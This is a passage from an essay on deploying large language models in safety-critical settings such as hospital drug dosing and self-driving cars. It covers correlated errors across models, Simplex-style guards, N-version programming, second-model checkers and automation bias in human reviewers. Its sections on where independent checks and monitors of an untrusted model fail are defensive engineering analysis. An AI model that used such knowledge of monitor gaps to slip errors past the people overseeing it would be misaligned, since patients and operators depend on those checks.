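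McDermid and colleagues propose a way to connect the two kinds of work. Upstream researchers would describe general ways in which models go wrong, and downstream engineers would turn each one into questions about their own product. For example, models often do worse when their inputs differ from their training data. An engineer moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would then ask whether the road signs have the same meanings and are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can read them. The hospital would ask whether its charts use the same units and abbreviations as those in the supplier's trials. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and the hospital would still have to do most of the work, but the idea is more useful to a hospital than a general safety score.

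### One model in many places

A fault in a widely used model can affect many patients at once. If a new drug has a name much like an old one's and the model mixes them up, every hospital that uses the model starts making the same mistake on the day the drug arrives. If pharmacists made the mistake instead, they would make it at different times and places, and colleagues would have time to warn each other.

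Copies of a narrow network would also share the same faults, so the risk of shared faults comes partly with any popular product. Breadth extends that risk across different jobs. The LLM that sets doses may also write the discharge summaries, answer the pharmacists' questions and, under another brand name, check prescriptions. McDermid and colleagues warn that two products adapted from the same underlying model may inherit the same limitations, which would undermine a design that relies on one to protect against the other. They also imagine a fault that hits the booking systems for all forms of transport at once.

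Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the developer can correct a known fault for everyone at once, as aircraft manufacturers do. Hospitals might get some protection by buying from different developers, but only if their models make different mistakes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

When two LLMs both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different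 companies and had different designs. The models tested are now old, but newer studies have found similar results.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If c is the average correlation between the errors of two models, then a panel of k models carries as much information as this number of independent ones:

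effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)c)

The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

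Even the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often every model in a group fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. The pairwise correlations predicted about eight. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. But Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks, which a computer marks by running the code.

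Choosing models from different families helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1%. Across 15 openly available models, Gorbett and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between families when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. At a 10% error rate, those correlations imply that both models would accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively, so a second model from another family would let through more than three times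 as many shared errors as an independent one. The measured improvement was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%, and with another way of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A more accurate second model would usually help more than a less similar one.

None of these studies used dosing decisions. A hospital would have to measure the overlap on its own charts, but it should not start by assuming independence. McDermid and colleagues suspect shared training data as a common cause, and developers all train on much the same public text.

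### How current models fail

The best models now rarely fail at simple tasks, but their failures are hard to foresee. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure these failures. They wrote short questions that need no expertise, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. Each question has three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The full test has 136 groups of four, or 544 questions. Each of the 18 models tested answered every question six times without tools.

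An ordinary benchmark score is the chance of a right answer on one try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
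| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The researchers chose the questions to make models fail, so the results exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, although most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written. People got 90.8% right on one try without a calculator, which is worse than the top models, but they were not tested 16 times.

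The distribution of failures matters more for safety than the scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it nearly always gets the same few questions wrong. A hospital that ran such a model three times and took the majority answer would therefore catch few of its mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got wrong.

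A model's success on one version of a question is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group of four versions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions together had 11 failures in 324 attempts. A tester who tried only one of those three would have seen almost no failures. Human intuition about which questions are hard doesn't reliably predict where models will fail either, because people did worst on logic and arithmetic, where models did best. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

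LLMs increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a hospital's record system, and errors can accumulate over the steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a 50-step task only about 60% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four questions from safety engineering: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are. They conclude that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability. Kelly and colleagues cite the paper's finding that agents' consistency and tolerance of changed conditions have improved more slowly than their accuracy.

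### Cummings's proposed ban

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, thinks failures like these rule out generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) is mainly about weapons but calls for a ban in every safety-critical system. The ban would last until researchers can predict when models are likely to hallucinate (make things up) and developers have a proper science of testing, with physical test ranges where they can safely try systems under real conditions.

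Cummings says that machines are good at skills, such as keeping a drone level, and at following rules, such as staying inside a given area. When the situation is uncertain and no rule fits, someone has to use judgement. Companies hope that an LLM can supply it, but she argues that a model which may invent facts adds uncertainty where there is already too much. She doubts that human supervisors can make up for this when decisions take seconds.

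Much of her evidence is about GPT-4, a model from 2023, and is now out of date. She cites studies in which it produced workable plans in about 12% of attempts, found routes in 10% to 15%, and got 43% to 68% of difficult eye diagnoses right. *Humanity's First Exam* is a different test, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on all 16 tries at its spatial questions, which greatly weakens the claim that such models cannot reason about space. The case for a ban would no longer hold if it rested on low scores.

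The argument from unpredictability has aged better. Cummings wants to know which conditions make errors more likely so that engineers can address them; she does not ask for perfect models. For example, if shadows in tunnels made a car's vision system detect objects that were not there, brighter headlights might help. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge is still missing for LLMs, since neither a model's success on a nearly identical question nor the question's difficulty for people is much help in predicting whether the model will fail.

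Whether that justifies a ban depends on the job. Engineers cannot predict which resistor will fail next, but they use resistors in aircraft because they know the failure rate and can design around it. The hospital's test of an LLM that copies patients' weights similarly measures how often the model errs on that hospital's charts, without predicting which ones. Unpredictability is therefore a serious objection where conditions vary a lot or the required failure rate is too low to test, but a weak one for a narrow clerical job with other checks behind it. Cummings's ban covers both kinds of job, because a miscopied weight can injure someone indirectly.

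Her evidence also does not isolate generative AI. She draws on self-driving car data, in which braking for nonexistent objects caused about twice as many crashes as failing to detect real ones. She says those cars did not use generative AI, so the crashes are evidence about neural networks in general, including narrow ones.

Cummings has since taken a somewhat different position on weapons. In the key points of *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she calls for "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans". This remedy is softer, but it concerns AI-enabled weapons of all kinds. Her view of generative AI has hardly changed, and she still describes it there as "highly unsuitable" for such weapons.

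Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at York, shares much of her concern without proposing a ban. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), he writes that letting generative AI control medical treatment or steer a car could be "extremely dangerous", because the technology comes with almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software depends on. He wants laboratory research, common standards and new methods of analysis before such uses, and expects this to take a long time. He also warns that a use that works well in a prototype may prove unworkable, because people find it very hard to judge what these models are good and bad at.

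### Rare situations

The best argument for breadth is that narrow systems fail in situations their designers did not expect. Cummings herself supplies some of the examples. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone was lost because it had no rule for protecting itself and the signal delay kept its remote operators from stepping in. Trucks that had to reverse to get round tight corners have also hit several self-driving cars. A human driver would have seen what the truck was doing and backed up, even without having practised it, because people know in general how trucks turn corners.

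An LLM has been trained on a lot of text about trucks and corners, and might work out the same thing. Habli and colleagues report that researchers are already building LLMs, and related models that also take images, into self-driving vehicles. There is now little doubt that broad models can deal with problems they were not trained on. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and such new results cannot have been in a model's training data.

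A car at a junction gets one attempt and has a second or two to make it, whereas a mathematician can throw away a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. This difference matters in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the top models got at least one of the 16 tries right in every group of questions, but even the best failed to get all 16 right in about 8% of groups.

Some of the models' typical mistakes could be dangerous in unusual situations. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise. A dosing model that did this would give a patient the usual dose even when the chart showed why it was dangerous. In another 31%, the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image. A driver has to judge these when a truck starts to reverse.

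A broad model could still be safer overall, depending on how it performs in ordinary cases. Suppose one chart in 10,000 is so unusual that the narrow dosing network always gets it dangerously wrong, and that the network makes only one dangerous error per million ordinary charts. If the LLM avoids a dangerous error on nine out of ten unusual charts, it prevents about nine such errors in every 100,000 charts. It is then safer overall only if it makes fewer than about nine dangerous errors per 100,000 ordinary charts. A trial that counted only its successes with unusual patients would miss its errors with ordinary ones.

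Engineers could try to get both benefits by using the narrow network most of the time and consulting the LLM only in unusual cases. But the narrow system would have to identify those cases, and it may not. In March 2023 a Cruise self-driving car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software did not recognise a vehicle with a flexible middle and in effect discarded the rear half, so it would not have flagged the case as unusual.

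## Putting an untrusted model behind independent checks

The Cruise car could not have requested help, because its software did not detect that half of the bus was missing. Engineers can add a guard, a separate check that runs alongside the model and blocks or replaces unsafe outputs, so they don't have to rely on the system to detect its own mistakes. The few lines of code that cap the pump's rate are a guard. A fixed cap is often not enough, because a machine that has reached its limit may already be moving too fast to stop.

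### Handing over in time

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a capable controller that nobody has to trust normally runs the machine. A simpler controller does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A switch, also verified, monitors the machine and hands control to the simpler controller before it is too late for that controller to prevent an accident. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controller with one based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747.

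Timing the handover is the difficult part. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine its position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI. Suppose the AI is flying the drone towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. The guidance system can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the switch checks the drone's position twice a second.

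At each check, the switch must allow for the worst the AI could do before the next one, which here is to accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. In half a second the drone would cover 10.5 metres and reach 22 metres per second. Its stopping distance would then be its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres. The switch must therefore take over if the boundary is less than 71 metres ahead. A switch that used only the current speed would not take over until the boundary was 50 metres ahead, which could be too late.

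This calculation depends on the brakes, the wind, the navigation system and the switch, all of which engineers can analyse, and not on how the AI works. The operator could therefore replace the AI every month without repeating the proof, although a worse AI would trigger more handovers.

The guard can also be much simpler than the machine it protects. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that a vet can monitor an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, and that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to show the state of a reactor core.

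Suppose the pump delivers a drug that raises blood pressure. Stopping the flow could kill the patient, so the simple controller might follow a fixed protocol that changes the rate in small steps according to the measured pressure. The switch would hand control to the simple controller when the pressure neared a limit, or when the model ordered a larger change than the protocol could undo in time. But patients respond differently to the same drug, so engineers cannot calculate how far a patient's pressure will move before the protocol corrects it, as they can calculate a drone's braking distance. They would have to leave a wide safety margin, which gives the model less room to do better than the protocol.

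A guard that can take control can also cause an accident, as MCAS did. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that both the check and the intervention add complexity and may create hazards of their own.

### Layers of protection and "guardrails"

Nuclear power stations have several layers of protection. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an operational system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system that stops the reactor if it leaves that range. Only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety target. The limitation system reduces the frequency of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

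Suppose the plant strays from its normal range ten times a year and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. Without a limitation system, the operator should expect a failure about once in 1,000 years. If a limitation system corrects nine out of ten of these deviations, the operator should expect a failure about once in 10,000 years, provided the shutdown system is no more likely to fail on the deviations that remain.

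An AI system can serve as a layer between a main system and its emergency backup even if it can't be shown to be reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a self-driving car whose main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup can detect only that something is there, so it brakes hard at the last moment. A separate AI safety system, which also detects only an unidentified obstacle, could change lanes earlier. If that system fails, the emergency backup can still brake.

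AI companies tend to call their protections "guardrails". The University of York's announcement *New white paper* (2024) suggests that this idea may be too simple and that safety engineering offers more specific ways to control the risks. The word is misleading because a guardrail on a road is separate from the car and works whatever the driver does. In AI, people use it for training a model to refuse requests, for instructions in a prompt, for a second model that filters outputs, and for ordinary code that enforces a limit. Only the ordinary code is much like a road guardrail. Training and prompts try to shape the model's own behaviour, and *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) notes that "prompts are not enforceable constraints".

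Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. The comparison is a little harsh, because better training reduces the number of errors that reach the independent checks. They welcome such training elsewhere as good practice, but object to counting it as proof.

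### From "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything"

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that checking gets harder as AI takes over more of a system. It describes a range that starts with "AI just does perception". Self-driving cars are near this end, because a lot of conventional engineering surrounds the AI. Further along the range, AI makes the system possible, but the system has one definite purpose, such as logistics. Engineers can still list the hazards of these systems and work out how rare failures have to be.

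Other products go further, with an LLM supplying most of the functions and a thin wrapper supplying the rest. Checking the LLM's work will then probably require AI too. In the most extreme case, "AI does everything", a general LLM with a few instructions and some tools does whatever a person at a computer might do. It is hard even to specify a correct result for such a system, let alone check for one.

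Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as the share of AI grows, attention shifts from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They think this is the wrong way round, because an opaque model provides little credible evidence that it is trustworthy.

However, the share of a system that is AI is only a rough guide to how hard the system is to check. A car's perception is difficult to check without more AI, even though cars are supposedly among the easier cases. An LLM may produce a nurses' rota entirely by itself, yet ordinary software can check in a fraction of a second that every shift has enough nurses and that nobody works two shifts in a row. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge such exceptions. It is more useful to ask whether something simpler than the model can detect a bad output.

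### What a guard does to the failure rate

The benefit of a guard depends on how many of the model's errors it misses:

system failures per demand = model's error rate × share of those errors that the guard misses

A demand here is any occasion when the system has to produce an output. Suppose the pump model is wrong on 1 demand in 50, and the guard misses 1 error in 1,000, whatever the kind. The system then fails on 2 demands in 100,000. If the guard instead misses 1 in 10 of the errors the model actually makes, the system fails on 2 demands in 1,000, 100 times as often.

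Both miss rates could describe the same guard. Testers might have found the lower one by feeding the guard random errors, such as misplaced decimal points. But the model's own errors might be plausible doses based on an out-of-date body weight, which are much harder to spot.

The next table converts both cases to hourly rates and shows which SIL's numerical limits each case meets. It counts every missed error as dangerous. The last row uses the low-demand measure.

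| How often the system has to produce an output | Guard independently misses 1 error in 1,000 | Guard misses 1 in 10 of the model's actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Once a minute | 1.2 × 10⁻³ per hour: no SIL | 0.12 per hour: no SIL |
| Once an hour | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour: no SIL | 2 × 10⁻³ per hour: no SIL |
| Once a day | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour: SIL 2 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour: no SIL |
| Once a month | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour: SIL 3 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour: SIL 1 |
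| Once a year | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand: SIL 4 | 2 × 10⁻³ per demand: SIL 2 |

A pump that gets a new dose every minute does not reach any SIL, even with the independent guard. If only one missed error in 1,000 could hurt the patient, the hourly rate with the independent guard falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is within SIL 1 and close to SIL 2. With the other guard, the rate falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which still does not reach SIL 1.

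To find out which case applies, the hospital has to test the guard on errors the model actually makes. By the zero-failure rule, the guard must catch about 3,000 such errors without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. A model that is wrong on 1 chart in 50 produces about 3,000 errors in 150,000 charts. If the developer improves the model to 1 error in 5,000 charts, the hospital needs 15 million charts. Improving the model therefore makes the guard harder to test, and the remaining errors may be the subtle ones the guard is worst at catching.

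False alarms also become a bigger problem as the model improves. Suppose the guard rejects 1 good dose in 100. It stops about one good dose for every two bad ones with the original model, but about 50 good doses for every bad one with the improved model. Nurses may then start to ignore the guard.

Engineers can also learn from the guard's records. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend setting stricter limits as well and counting how often they are breached, even when the breaches are not dangerous in themselves. For example, a self-driving car might have to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design may be at fault. The hospital could similarly count how often the model proposes a dose just under the cap, instead of waiting for a patient to be harmed.

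### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion (3 × (10⁻⁶)²). At one input per second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

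Testing cannot easily show whether versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours, hundreds of times more often than independence would predict. Engineers who tested them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs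 would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent, but this happened 1,255 times.

Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a group of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on only about 1.5 in a million.

Many joint failures came from mistakes that seemed to have nothing in common and were sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Certain inputs were hard, and the programmers got them wrong in different ways. In one case, the failures of a participant in California with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with those of a student in Virginia with no professional experience.

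Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. Their own later experiment had used a stricter process and found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. Their specification was short to leave the programmers free, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms. Counting identical faults is also a poor measure of independence, which depends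 on whether programs fail on the same inputs. A NASA-led study with 20 programs had measured such shared failures and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

This answers most of the criticism, but some doubts remain. Knight and Leveson accepted that professionals might produce different results, and they claimed only that independence did not hold for this particular problem. Shape of Code notes that later experiments had much lower error rates and suggests that the use of student programmers explains the difference. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that in another experiment, with 20 programs, less than 12% of the 61 faults were correlated, and that proper testing would easily have caught most of the shared ones. But the two difficult shared faults both came from ambiguities in the specification, which every programmer working from the same document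 faces.

### One language model checking another

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then got all one million inputs right. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

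Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

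Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting cannot help when two of the three programs share a mistake, because they outvote the one that is right.

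A hospital that asks a second LLM to check the first one's doses has a similar problem, because even models from different developers tend to share errors. Suppose each model gets 1 chart in 50 wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the figure that Gorbett and colleagues measured between model families. The second model would then miss about 27% of the first one's errors, compared with 2% if the errors were independent. The check would reduce failures from 20 charts in 1,000 to between five and six. The result for doses could be better or worse, since the correlation came from models judging simple false statements.

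The best argument for AI checkers is that checking can be easier than deciding. A model that struggles to choose a dose for a newborn may easily notice that a proposed dose is meant for an adult. The programs in both experiments had the same job and inputs, so the results do not rule out a checker with a different job and different information. For example, the hospital could give the checker the patient's weight from the scales in the bed instead of from the chart, and ask it only whether the dose is within the published range for that weight. The hospital should also withhold the first model's explanation, which might lead the checker into the same mistake. However, ordinary code may be able to answer a question that specific.

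Bloomfield and Rushby accept an AI-based checker if it differs from the system it monitors and is demonstrably more reliable. A checker that has not met this standard can still catch some errors before they reach the next layer, but the hospital should not use it as the last safeguard.

### Where guards work and where they fail

Guards work best when an output is hard to produce but easy to check. For plans, schedules, program code and many physical designs, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it does not matter how an AI reached its answer if the answer passes checks by a verified, conventional tool. Dai and colleagues write that an external checker turns the generator into a "proposal mechanism". For example, an LLM can translate a customer's requirements from English into a formal language. A verification tool then returns an error report, and the LLM tries again until the tool finds no problems.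 However, the tool may not detect that the formal version misrepresents what the customer wanted. Checking tools may also fail on unusual designs, as an aerodynamic simulator might on a lopsided aeroplane.

Guards are much weaker when they depend on the model for their information about the world. Suppose the AI in a car turns camera images into a map of nearby objects and plans a path through them, and a verified guard checks the path against the same map. If the AI misses a pedestrian, the map will omit her and the guard will approve a path that hits her.

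A second perception system with its own sensors could help, but engineers then have to reconcile its output with the first system's. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other objects, so it never correctly predicted her path.

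Engineers can also use a guard that needs less perception. Automatic emergency braking only has to detect that something is in the way, which it can do without AI. In tests by the American Automobile Association, such systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against collisions from the side at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards for different conditions, such as radar with hard braking in dense traffic, and longer-range cameras with speed adjustment on motorways. It may be easier to change the task itself, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own isolated track so that it does not need to recognise cyclists.

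Even a guard that detects every danger needs a safe way to respond. A train can usually stop where it is, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. In such cases the guard needs a simple controller that can keep the machine going, which takes far more work to build and verify than an off switch.

The fallback also needs enough time to work. If a drug acts within minutes and wears off as quickly, the guard can monitor the patient's blood pressure and correct the rate. With a slower drug, the first sign of an overdose may be a blood test hours later, when the drug is already in the patient's body. For such a drug, the guard has to detect a wrong dose before the pump delivers it, without relying on the patient's response.

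### How far this weakens Dobbe's conclusion

Dobbe pointed out that a safe system can contain an unreliable part, and guards are the clearest example. They also weaken his case for leaving general-purpose AI out of many safety-critical uses. When ordinary software can check the outputs and the system has a safe fallback and time to reach it, unsafe outputs need not cause damage, and the model's opacity is no reason to reject it. Understanding every weight in the AI would not strengthen the proof that the drone stays inside its airspace.

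Dobbe's preference for simplicity still applies to the part that provides safety. The drone's switch, the reactor's shutdown system and the cap on the pump's rate must be simple enough to analyse. If nobody can build such a part, the hospital can rely only on the model's record and on a second model that makes some of the same errors, and together these are weak evidence when a mistake could kill. In those uses, his advice to reconsider the model is sound.

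Guards also have a drawback that supports his view. In a Simplex design, the simple controller must be able to keep the patient safe by itself. If the fixed protocol treats patients about as well as the LLM does, the hospital can use the protocol alone and avoid the switch, the false alarms and the 150,000 test charts. A guarded model is worth using only if patients do noticeably better with it, within the guard's limits, than with the protocol.

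## People as the check on the model

Ordinary code cannot check whether a dose suits the patient, and a second LLM would make some of the same mistakes as the first. The usual solution is for the model to recommend a dose and a nurse to decide whether to give it.

To stop a bad dose, the nurse has to notice that something is wrong, know better than the model, have time to act, and have the authority to overrule the model. Even if each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

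### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they sound. Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators need them when something has already gone wrong. People who have only been watching also lack a feel for what the system is doing. Operators who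 ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". That is a little too strong for the pump, since a nurse who could not choose the best dose may still recognise a terrible one. But it does apply to wrong doses that look reasonable.

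### An operator who stopped watching

When the Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road, the last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight while passing the same stretch of road. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking, which was enough to prevent the crash.

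The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for relying on her so heavily. Uber's software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

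Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, so the operator had little reason to expect trouble. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at detecting failures as the failures become rarer, which implies that human monitoring tends to get worse as a model improves.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A nurse who approves doses one at a time at least has to respond to each one, unlike a driver on a quiet road. Researchers study this kind of approval by giving people deliberately wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard contrary information.

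*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points.

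An earlier experiment found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

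People also defer to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. A hospital that replaced the model with a senior colleague would still have some of the same problem, though the colleague would not advise every ward at once.

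### What fluent text does

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw only a category on a standard scale, with no explanation, so automation bias does not require confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes the bias worse. Indirect evidence also suggests this, but the paper found no study that had tested it directly.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts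 safe.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it had a fault that made a test fail visibly, and sometimes it had a fault that the available tests did not catch. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. When a test fails, people know that something is wrong and only have to find out what. Without a failed test, they have to notice the fault themselves, which is hard when a wrong answer is written as well as a right one.

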